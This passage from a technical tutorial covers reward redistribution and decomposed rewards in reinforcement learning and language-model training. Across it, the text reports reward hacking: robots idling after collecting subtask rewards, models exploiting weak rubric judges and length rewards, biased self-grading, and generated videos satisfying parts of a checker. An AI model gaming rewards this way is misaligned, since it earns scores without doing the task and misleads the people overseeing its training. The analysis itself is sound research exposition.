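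$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_k\big(G_k-d_k^{\top}r\big)^2+\lambda\lVert r\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_k d_kd_k^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_k d_kG_k$$

The $\lambda$ term keeps the rewards small and makes the answer unique when the data alone do not determine it. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the only unknown rewards are those for picking up the key and opening the door.

| Recorded episodes | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|
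| 10 with key and door | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 with key and door, 10 with key only | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 with key and door, 1,000 with key only | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The data in the first row cannot separate the two events, so the equal split comes entirely from the preference for small rewards. Recording more successes would not change the split.

An agent trained on the first row's rewards could earn 0.48 by picking up the key and stopping, although the true return would be 0. Unlike RUDDER, this method has no correction at the end of the episode. If the agent exploits the error and the algorithm refits the rewards to the new episodes, the reward for picking up the key almost disappears. But the refitted rewards are then close to the original sparse reward, which gives the agent no early guidance.

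The two methods assign different credit to the key because they estimate different things. Least squares fits a reward function that accounts for every return, and here that function gives reward only for the door. RUDDER measures how much picking up the key raises the expected return under the current policy. That increase can be large even if the key has no reward of its own.

Efroni and colleagues' error bound does not guarantee that the rewards of events that always occur together can be separated. It limits $e^{\top}Ae$, where $e=\hat r-r$ is the error in the estimated rewards and $A$ is the matrix inverted in the formula above. Each new episode increases the weight $A$ gives to the combinations of rewards that the episode tests. If the key and the door always occur together, the weight on the difference between their rewards never grows, so the bound never forces the error in that difference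 to shrink.

Their algorithm therefore gives a bonus to policies that would test uncertain combinations. If the effects of actions on the state are known in advance, the reward it loses during learning grows at most as $SAH\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $K$ episodes. But finding the policy with the best bonus is computationally intractable. A practical alternative draws a plausible reward function at random and follows the best policy for it. Its bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$.

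### Estimating a long sum from a few steps

When a neural network computes $\hat r$, each training example requires running it on every step of an episode. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce this cost by picking $K$ of the $T$ steps at random and multiplying the sum of their rewards by $T/K$. If $I$ is the set of chosen steps, training minimises the average of

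$$\Big(G-\frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

The estimate of the sum is correct on average, but squaring its random error adds a penalty. For each episode, the expected loss is

$$\Big(G-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2+\frac{T^2}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\operatorname{Var}_t\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The variance is taken over the steps of an episode, so the penalty favours rewards that vary little within it. The penalty is zero when $K=T$. When $K=1$ and all episodes have the same length, the penalty is so strong that each state–action pair gets the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$.

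Suppose half the recorded episodes are successes and half are failures in which the agent picks up the key, all ten steps long and identical until the last step. With $K=1$, opening the door gets a reward of 0.1. Picking up the key now gets 0.05, but so does every step of the walk. The fitted returns are also wrong, at 0.55 for a success and 0.45 for a failure.

The penalty works poorly when the reward belongs to one step. In a successful episode of 1,000 steps with $K=64$, assigning the whole reward of 1 to a single step incurs a penalty of 14.6, while predicting no reward gives a loss of only 1. A flat reward of 0.001 per step gives a loss of zero. The method therefore suits tasks in which most steps contribute to the reward.

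Ren and colleagues tested their method on robots simulated in MuJoCo. They withheld the usual reward for each step and gave the agent the sum at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per task, their method with $K=64$ generally learned faster and reached better policies than RUDDER, uniform redistribution and two methods that learn auxiliary rewards. In most tasks it also beat a version without the variance penalty. Since many sets of step rewards can fit the same returns, a preference for smooth ones may help rule out useless solutions. Each return was a sum of step rewards by construction, so these experiments do not test cases where the additive assumption fails.

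### Dividing the reward by place as well as time

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-shot Policy Learning with Spatial Temporal Reward Decomposition on Contingency-aware Observation*, split a final reward among both the steps of an episode and regions of the scene. In the video game Super Mario Bros, they divided the area around Mario into eight small squares. A network scored each square for each of five possible actions, and training made the sum of these scores over the episode match a final reward based on the distance travelled. With $W_l(s_t)$ for the contents of square $l$, the predicted return is

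$$\hat G=\sum_t\sum_{l=1}^{8}S\big(W_l(s_t),a_t\big)$$

The scoring network applies wherever a monster or pit appears, so the researchers could use it in a level the agent had never played. A second network predicted Mario's movements, and a planner looked ten steps ahead for actions with high scores. The table gives the resulting scores.

| Reward used for planning | Training level | New level |
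|---|---|---|
| Learned, split by time and place | 1,359 | 790 |
| Learned, split by time only | 1,258 | 737 |
| Hand-written, for moving right | 1,041 | 588 |

Most of the improvement over the hand-written reward came from learning a reward for each step. Splitting the learned reward by place raised the score by a further 7–8%. In a second task, a robot arm had to reach across a table with obstacles. Across four layouts, the arm averaged 87 to 113 steps with the learned reward and 102 to 161 with a hand-written one.

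RUDDER needed 1,852 to 2,000 steps in the same layouts. However, Xu and colleagues used its rewards for planning, not to train a policy as RUDDER normally does. When they replaced the learned model of the arm's movements with a perfect one, RUDDER needed only 194 to 214 steps, so much of the gap came from how RUDDER's rewards interacted with errors in the learned model.

To check whether the scores were meaningful, the researchers mapped the highest-scoring action at each location in an unfamiliar level. The actions were mostly sensible, such as jumping over monsters, but the scores did not account for the game's Piranha Plants, which were absent from the training level. The network scores patches of pixels, so a person reading the map has to work out which object explains each score. The researchers did not test whether other people would interpret the maps the same way.

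### Finding the variables behind each reward

Robots and other simulated systems often describe their state as a list of named quantities, such as the height of the torso or the angle of a knee. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, use such lists to learn which quantities affect the hidden reward. Their method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), models the reward at each step as

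$$r_t=g\big(C^{s\to r}\odot s_t,\;C^{a\to r}\odot a_t,\;\epsilon_t\big)$$

Each mask $C$ consists of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies each quantity by its mask entry, so a zero removes that quantity. The function $g$ is a neural network and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise. Further masks record which quantities affect which others at the next step. Training minimises the errors in the return and the predicted next state, plus a penalty for every connection the model uses.

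The agent's policy then receives only the quantities that affect the reward, directly or through other quantities. GRD would therefore keep the key's location, which RD2's masks could drop because they only have to predict the current reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the causal connections and the hidden rewards are identifiable from the states, actions and returns. They assume, among other things, that no hidden variable influences several of the observed ones and that the causal structure stays the same over time. The guarantee cannot cover every task with delayed rewards. Suppose the agent cannot drop the key, and the state includes the time left. An alternative reward could give 0.4 for the key and 0.6 for the door, then subtract 0.4 on the last step if the agent has the key but the door is still closed. Without discounting, this gives the same return as the original reward in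 every episode, so the two cannot be distinguished by their returns. The penalty on connections might favour the original reward because it depends on fewer quantities.

In the MuJoCo experiments, GRD outperformed earlier redistribution methods. Zhang and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with visualisations. The masks can show that a reward depends on torso height and knee angle, but $g$ can combine these in any way, so GRD does not give each quantity its own share of the reward.

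### Asking a language model what to measure

In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o a description of the task and of each number in the state, and ask it to write a program that scores the agent's behaviour on several criteria. The model writes five versions and combines them into one. They then run the combined program on random states and return any error messages to the model until the program works. In four tasks, this check raised the share of programs that ran from between 0% and 40% to 100%.

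For a simulated human that has to stand up, the program returned six measurements: the torso's height, its orientation, its movement, the joints' angles, the joints' speeds and the effort used. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the list of measurements, a small network $f$ turns them into a reward and trains on the familiar squared error:

$$\Big(G-\sum_t f\big(\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)^2$$

The programs considerably reduced the number of inputs and kept information relevant to the reward. The table compares the raw state with the measurements by the average correlation of each number with the true reward per step.

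| Task | Numbers in state | Measurements (average) | Correlation, state | Correlation, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 17 | 4.8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Standing up | 376 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Six agents covering targets | 26 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Six-agent predator and prey | 28 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

On the running task, the average error in the reward per step was 0.7, compared with 9.6 for ordinary least squares and 10.7 for Ren and colleagues' method without the variance penalty. Over five runs per task, agents trained with Latent Reward consistently outperformed those trained with earlier redistribution methods, and sometimes matched or outperformed agents that received the true reward at every step. Latent Reward also did well on a new task that the researchers invented to rule out the language model recalling a known solution. It did better than a reward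 function written entirely by the language model, so fitting $f$ to the returns was useful.

Qu and colleagues call the measurements interpretable but did not test them with people, and the names can be misleading. In the standing-up program, the measurement labelled as the torso's orientation is one minus the sum of the absolute values of four numbers that encode the torso's rotation. An upright torso and an exactly upside-down one both get the highest possible score, 0. Fitting $f$ to the returns does not correct the label. Because $f$ is a network, the reward is not a sum with one term per measurement, so a chart of the six measurements would not show how much each contributed to the reward.

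The language model can, however, help identify which of several events that occur together caused the reward. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that must find a hidden button to open a door, in a room where a light switch is easier to reach. The light is on in most early successes, so a method that fits rewards to the returns may reward the agent for switching it on. A language model can judge that the light is irrelevant and leave it out of the reward. This judgment relies on general knowledge rather than evidence from the task, so the model would wrongly leave out the light if the agent needed it to find the button.

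### Fitting the rewards before exploring

Even a reward that perfectly matches all the data can prevent an agent from collecting the data that would correct it. Chen and colleagues prove this using a two-step task with two actions. The choice at the first step makes no difference. At the second step, action A is slightly better than action B, but another reward function ranks B above A.

| Reward function | Step 1 | Step 2, A | Step 2, B | Total with A | Total with B |
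|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the agent has only tried B, both functions predict the observed total of 0.39 exactly. Suppose the algorithm selects the false function and then uses it to look for a good policy. It chooses B and observes 0.39 again, as the false function predicted, so the fit need not change. In the worst case this continues forever, and the agent never discovers that A would earn 0.40.

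The algorithm in this proof already favours optimistic estimates of the value of actions, but this does not help because it fixes the rewards before applying the optimism. The resulting loss in this example is only 0.01, but further training does not remove it. Chen and colleagues instead choose the reward and value functions together. Once there is enough data, the true function gives the highest total still consistent with the observations, 0.40, so the agent tries A. The result contradicts the false function's prediction of 0.38.

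In such a small task, the agent would eventually try A by chance if its choices were partly random. In a long task, the alternative it would learn from may be an entire sequence of actions, which it is very unlikely to take by chance.

### Before the first success

If every episode returns 0, RUDDER's network learns to predict 0 at every step, and least squares assigns a reward of 0 to every action. The standard robot experiments hardly test this case. Their final reward is the sum of the ordinary rewards from up to 1,000 steps, so even two poor attempts usually get different returns. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, these tasks are sparse in time but not in space.

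Qu and colleagues also tested a stricter version of the running task, with a reward of 1 if the robot travelled more than 500 units and 0 otherwise. Latent Reward outperformed the other methods, but some episodes must have passed the threshold first, because it could not learn anything useful while every reward was 0.

RUDDER stores episodes with unexpected rewards and trains on them more often, so that it learns more from rare successes. Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest that if people can already do the task, recordings of them doing it could also fill this store. RUDDER could then identify which of their steps mattered.

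## Rewarding subtasks in language-model and robot training

GRPO, the language-model training method described earlier, also needs some successes before it can learn from a success-only reward. For each task, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The update makes every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt in ten earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so the advantage is 2.85 for the success and −0.32 for each failure. If all ten fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives no gradient. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in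 this case.

### Puzzles that a model almost never solves

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In FlowFree, the solver joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. The model first learned from videos of correct solutions, then trained with GRPO in groups of 16 attempts. The table shows the percentage of test puzzles the model solved.

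| Puzzle | Before GRPO | Reward for success only | Decomposed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The success-only reward worked for mazes, which the model could often solve already. In FlowFree, about 68% of groups would contain no success at the start of training if every puzzle were equally hard. The true share is probably higher, because puzzles vary in difficulty and failures cluster on the harder ones.

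The decomposed reward gives partial credit to failed attempts. For FlowFree, it is a weighted sum of four quantities that a program can check: valid paths between dots (weight 0.15), dots left in their original places (0.35), connected regions of each colour (0.30) and the share of the grid filled by valid paths (0.20). For mazes, it multiplies a score for connecting start to goal by a score for respecting walls, so a path that does only one of these receives a low reward.

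With 1,000 test puzzles of each kind, the 0.7-point difference on mazes is within sampling error, while the 5.4-point difference on FlowFree is well outside it. Zhu and colleagues report one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. They also trained the decomposed version on all three puzzles together. On Sokoban, it raised the success rate from 2.9% to 6.1%.

These components are new rewards, not shares of the reward for success. In FlowFree, the largest weight is for leaving the dots in place, which a video can do without solving any of the puzzle. When the researchers removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, training could produce implausible images that satisfied parts of the checker.

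### Dividing one reward among named skills

Terzolo and colleagues divide the existing reward instead of adding to it. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks (RLDS), starts from a fixed list of subtasks with weights $\varphi_k$ that sum to 1. For ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, the list has six subtasks, including identifying the right objects, acting in the right order and applying scientific principles.

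After each attempt, the model grades its own work on each subtask from 1 to 5 and names a pivot for each. In a successful attempt, this is the earliest step on which success depended. In a failed attempt, it is the earliest step at which that skill went wrong. If $g_{i,k}$ is the grade for subtask $k$ in attempt $i$, the subtask's share of the reward and its advantage are

$$r_{i,k}=R_i\,\frac{g_{i,k}-1}{\sum_j(g_{i,j}-1)},\qquad A_{i,k}=r_{i,k}-\bar r_k$$

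where $\bar r_k$ is the group's average share for that subtask. If every grade is 1, all subtasks get equal shares. The shares always add up to $R_i$, so the model cannot increase the recorded reward by grading itself generously.

RLDS then distributes each subtask's advantage over the tokens of the attempt:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_k\varphi_k\,A_{i,k}\,m_{i,k}(t)$$

The function $m_{i,k}$ is a bell curve centred on the pivot, with a standard deviation of one turn. It averages 1 over the attempt, so it moves credit between tokens without changing the total. The divisor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the attempts' weighted advantages across the whole training batch.

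Suppose the model gives opposite grades to the two science attempts described earlier. Both earned 0.4, but attempt A lacked the right materials and attempt B misread the result.

| Attempt | Grades (gathering, interpreting) | Shares | Advantages | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5 | 0, 0.4 | −0.2, +0.2 | 0 |
| B | 5, 1 | 0.4, 0 | +0.2, −0.2 | 0 |

GRPO's scalar advantage is also 0 for both attempts. The model can learn from the grades only because of how their advantages are placed on tokens. Suppose attempt B has ten turns of equal length, with a pivot for gathering at turn 3 and one for interpreting at turn 8. Before division by $\sigma$, the tokens at turn 3 get about +0.4 and those at turn 8 about −0.4. The update therefore reinforces the gathering and discourages the misreading. If both pivots were at the same turn, the two advantages would cancel at every token.

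This cancellation is general. The shares add up to the reward, so with $K$ equal weights

$$\sum_k\varphi_k A_{i,k}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{K}$$

which is the numerator of GRPO's advantage on a different scale. With unequal weights, the grades also change how strongly the update favours an attempt. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid with hidden dangers, path planning has a weight of 0.35 and awareness of the grid's edges has a weight of 0.10. A successful attempt contributes 0.35 to the weighted sum if its grades assign all the credit to path planning, but only 0.10 if they assign it all to the edges. Fixing the total reward therefore does not fully protect training from biased self-grading.

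Each skill's share also depends on the other grades in the same attempt. If the reward is 1 and both skills are graded 5, each gets 0.5. If the second skill is graded 3 instead, the first gets 0.67, although the model performed it no better.

When the reward is 0, every share is 0, regardless of the grades. FrozenLake gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so an agent that identifies every hole but then plans a bad route gets no credit for identifying the holes. If other attempts in the group succeeded, that skill can get a negative advantage. If no attempt succeeded, every advantage is 0, as under GRPO.

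RLDS uses retries to produce successes in such groups. The model writes a reflection on some of its worst attempts, returns to a step it identifies as a likely mistake and tries again. The retries join the original attempts in the group, so one successful retry is enough to make the rewards differ. The model also trains directly on successful retries and the reflections that led to them.

### Results on four benchmarks

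Terzolo and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on ScienceWorld, FrozenLake and two research tasks. The research tasks are HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and DeepResearch, which requires long answers with citations. The table compares RLDS with GRPO.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | 95% interval | Change in time per training step |
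|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 11.5 | 9.8 to 13.3 | −11% |
| FrozenLake | 9.8 | 7.0 to 12.8 | +139% |
| HotpotQA | within noise | – | +126% |
| DeepResearch | within noise | – | +64% |

The researchers attribute this pattern to how much the skills differ within an attempt and how far apart the pivots are. In ScienceWorld, the average pivot ranged from about turn 2 for setting subgoals to between turns 11 and 13 for reasoning and tracking changes, whereas HotpotQA allows only five turns. Four benchmarks are too few to establish the relationship, though it is consistent with the formula, which has little effect when all the pivots are close together.

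The gains in the table include the effect of the retries, because GRPO had none, so the 11.5 and 9.8 points do not estimate what the decomposition alone contributed. Comparison with a separate reflect-and-retry baseline isolates the decomposition, because that baseline had the same retries and extra training but used GRPO's scalar advantage. Terzolo and colleagues plot this baseline's best scores, but they state their gains and intervals only against GRPO without retries.

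The intervals also do not show how much the scores would change if training were repeated, because the researchers resampled the validation tasks but kept each trained model fixed. They measured validation scores every ten steps and reported each run's best, which tends to select lucky results. Both methods trained for the same number of steps, but not for the same computing time. On FrozenLake, RLDS took 10.3 hours and GRPO took 4.3.

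Writing the list of subtasks took several tries for each task. Terzolo and colleagues recommend choosing subtasks that are successive stages of the task, such as planning a search and then extracting evidence. General abilities such as "reasoning" and "tool use" tended to have their pivots at the same turn, which removes the benefit of assigning credit to each one separately.

Dividing a reward into parts also keeps the faults of the original. ScienceWorld's simulator gives partial credit for classifying an object even if the agent has not run the required experiment. To discourage this shortcut, the researchers multiply the score by 0.25 when an agent earns at least half the credit on a classification task without taking any experimental action.

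### Too many rewarded steps for a robot

*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for subtasks that a robot completes, even if the attempt fails overall. The researchers trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A language model reads each instruction and proposes subtasks, and the researchers keep only those that represent progress and that the simulator can check. To pack a lunch, the robot must open the box, add the chicken and the apple in either order, and close the box. Closing the box earns a reward only if the food is already inside.

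Each subtask pays once. If the robot takes time $T$ and people demonstrating the task took $T_d$ on average, the payment is

$$\lambda=\frac{0.6}{1+T/T_d}$$

A robot that matches the demonstrations' speed gets a reward of 0.3, and one that takes three times as long gets 0.15. Completing the whole task adds 2.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the model GR00T-N1.5 succeeded 41.3% of the time when trained with only the final reward. Adding a fixed reward for each subtask raised this to 47.4%. Adjusting the subtask reward for speed added 0.5 points, and requiring the right order added 1.3, so most of the improvement came from the fixed reward. These tests used PPO, which trains a separate network to estimate the value of each state and can link a reward to the movement that earned it.

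Yin and colleagues also varied how finely they divided each task. The last column shows the total reward the robot receives for subtasks if it matches the demonstrations' pace.

| Average number of rewarded subtasks | Success rate (%) | Total for subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 45.9 | 0.3 |
| 2.4 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 50.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 46.6 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 44.1 | 4.2 |
| 29 | 43.6 | 8.7 |
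| 52 | 37.6 | 15.6 |

With five subtasks, the robot receives rewards for events such as grasping the chicken and putting it in a bowl. With 52, it also receives rewards for moving its gripper slightly closer, touching the object and closing its fingers. The rewards for these small steps add up to almost eight times the reward for completing the task, and the robot succeeds less often than it does with no subtask rewards.

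Adding subtasks changes both the timing of the rewards and their total, so the researchers tested each factor separately. In the timing test, they kept the same 80 subtasks across the 16 tasks, in the same required order, but gave the reward for 78 of them at an earlier point in the same movement. For example, the robot might get the reward partway through a grasp instead of after a secure grasp. An early reward can go to a movement that later fails, and success fell from 50.4% to 47.4% in this test.

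To test the effect of the total reward, the researchers kept the version with 14 subtasks per task and capped the combined reward. Success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%, recovering more than half of the loss from the peak. Neither test used the version with 52 subtasks, so the two factors may not fully explain its decline. They repeated the evaluations three times, which measures variation in testing but not in training.

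The success rate also depends on the size and pace of the rewards. It was 40.0% when the researchers reduced the constant in the reward formula from 0.6 to 0.2, and 46.5% when they raised it to 2. Replacing the demonstration times with an equal time allowance for every subtask reduced the success rate from 49.2% to 43.1%. That is lower than with fixed rewards, so using a poor estimate of the right pace can be worse than ignoring pace.

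Yin and colleagues observed some robots collecting the subtask rewards and then standing idle until time ran out. Unlike potential-based shaping, this method never subtracts those rewards later, so a robot can still earn a positive total without finishing the task. Rewarding each subtask only once prevents endless repetition but not idling.

Subtask rewards also helped less when they were added together before the update. GRPO, which here compared only the total for each attempt, reached 44.9% success, while PPO reached 49.1%. The two algorithms differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the two-attempt example, in which credit is useful only if it reaches the right step.

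All these experiments took place in simulation, where a program can directly check whether an object is in a bowl. A physical robot would have to infer this from its sensors, and its mistakes would become errors in the reward.

### Rubrics for answers without an automatic check

Many answers written by language models have no state that a program can inspect. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model judge whether the answer meets them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each question. For a question about treating severe acidosis, the criteria include recommending a safe dose, showing the calculation and explaining why doctors at first correct only part of the imbalance. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum is

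$$R=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads all the criteria and returns one score from 1 to 10, and this version did best overall. The table compares the HealthBench scores of models trained this way with those of models trained on a 1–10 score without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

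| Basis for the training reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Single score, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the right-hand column, the judge without a rubric compared each answer with a reference answer, and the language model that wrote the rubric used a reference answer to write the criteria. The rubric improved the result by 8.1 points without reference answers and by 4.2 points with them. The often-cited gap between 23.9% and 35.9% therefore combines the effects of the rubric and the reference answers. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it may favour models trained with rubrics.

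*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct test of the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, changing only how they combined the reward criteria. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed rubrics and appropriateness with separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. A language model judged both. The figures for trained models are averages over three training runs.

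| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria, all required | 33.8 | 34.9 |

Judging the criteria one at a time and taking a weighted sum of the results raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. A single score for the whole list did better on both measures. The weighted sum was the easiest version of the reward to read, but it gave the worst outcome of the three training methods.

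This happened because easy criteria could make up for a missed essential one. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the summed reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, similar to the change of about one point from rewording an answer without changing its meaning. Models trained on the sum wrote answers about four times as long as before. When told only that a baby had a fever, one model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required the answer not to bury its advice to seek care in other text.

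Length alone did not explain the loss. When the researchers halved the length limit, answers became 42% shorter but appropriateness rose only to 27.1. Changing the criteria's weights left appropriateness at 25.3. Grouping the criteria helped because an answer then got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in that group. The criteria are not additively independent, because advice about fluids has little value in an answer that omits an emergency referral.

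Requiring everything at once makes the reward sparse again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes ProRubric, which rewrites each group as a single requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Its appropriateness was 36.8 with two to five groups and 36.9 with one. But with one group, all the attempts in about two thirds of the sets got the same reward, so those sets gave GRPO no training signal. Coverage was also lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0.

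None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level, and the results varied by subject. The weighted sum also reduced appropriateness in science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in writing. In science, neither the single score nor the grouping of the original criteria recovered more than 3.2 points.

A judge's mistakes give the model another way to game individual criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models learned to exploit weak judges that gave credit for meeting part of a compound criterion, for points an answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic. Stronger judges reduced this exploitation. But where the rubric left out important faults, judges with the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Grouping criteria creates more compound requirements,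 so it may be safe only with a judge that checks every part.

Some researchers make individual criteria harder to exploit by changing how each one contributes to the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot rely on a fixed template. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) limits each criterion's score to the range between the group's typical low and high scores before adding the criteria's scores together.

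### Normalising rewards before adding them

When a reward has several components, GRPO normally adds them and then normalises the total. This can erase differences in the size of the total. Suppose a model makes two attempts and can earn 1 for a correct answer and 1 for the right format. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both.

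Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the training batch:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

Before the final rescaling, an attempt that earned both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41, and one that earned a single reward has 0.71.

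Normalising rewards separately does not distinguish every combination of them. If one attempt earns only the reward for correctness and the other only the reward for format, their normalised values cancel, just as the subtask advantages did under RLDS. The same happens in larger groups whenever there are two equally weighted rewards and every attempt has the same total, because a gain in one reward then always comes with an equal loss in the other. Liu and colleagues say their method separates the attempts in a three-attempt case of this kind, but their formula gives all three an advantage of 0. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that adding rewards before normalising always discards such trade-offs, while normalising first generally preserves them, but not always.

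Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the rewards' relative importance. In a group of 16 attempts, a reward that only one attempt earns has a standard deviation of 0.25, while one that eight attempts earn has a standard deviation of 0.52, so a point of the rarer reward counts about twice as much. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore describes the method as implicit weighting. The weights shift during training as the model gets better at one component or another.

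Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on a task that required a model to call software tools correctly and in a set format. They used the same rewards for both orders and averaged the results over five runs.

| Model size | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Add, then normalise | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Normalise, then add | 32.8% | 80.7% |
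| 3 billion parameters | Add, then normalise | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | Normalise, then add | 40.9% | 82.2% |

The results on mathematics and programming were more mixed. With a 7-billion-parameter model, normalising the rewards separately raised accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 50.2% to 53.1%, but slightly lowered it on two other sets of problems. On programming with three rewards, code from both methods passed about the same proportion of tests, but the code from separate normalisation had fewer bugs.

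Neither method prevented the model from favouring an easy reward. In the mathematics experiments, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length score became nearly perfect within about 100 steps under both methods, while accuracy fell at first. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

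Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer worked better. With separate normalisation, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the limit. The condition removes the incentive to give short wrong answers, but a group with no correct answers then earns no reward for length.

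Without such conditions, a high score on one component can outweigh a serious failure on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of caregiver agents, points out that separate normalisation treats safety as just one reward among several, so an attempt that violates a safety rule but scores 8 for reaching its goal can get a higher advantage than a safe attempt that scores 5.

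## Reading features out of learned reward models

A rubric lists its criteria before training begins, but many reward models have no such list. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train a language model to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $R(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to question $x$, the training assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

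$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)]}}$$

In a Bradley-Terry reward model, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. Because the score is a single number, it does not show whether an answer scored well for its accuracy, length or layout.

### From one score to a list of terms

The last layer of a reward model does simple arithmetic. It receives a list of several thousand numbers, $h$, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results: $R=w^{\top}h+b$. This is already a sum, but the individual numbers in $h$ seldom correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites $h$ as a combination of a few active features, where $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is the pattern that the feature adds to $h$:

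$$h\approx\hat h=\sum_i f_i d_i+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Substituting this into the last layer gives one term per feature, plus a remainder:

$$R=\sum_i \omega_i f_i+c+w^{\top}(h-\hat h),\qquad \omega_i=w^{\top}d_i$$

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) call the sum of terms a scorecard. The invented example below uses three features to compare two answers to a medical question.

| Term | Weight | Answer A: activity | Answer A: points | Answer B: activity | Answer B: points |
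|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Explains step by step | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Repeats disclaimers | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | – | – | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Scorecard total | – | – | 1.7 | – | 2.0 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.3 | – | −0.2 |
| Actual score | – | – | 2.0 | – | 1.8 |

The reward model scores answer A higher, but the scorecard total is higher for answer B, so the scorecard's named terms don't explain the model's ranking.

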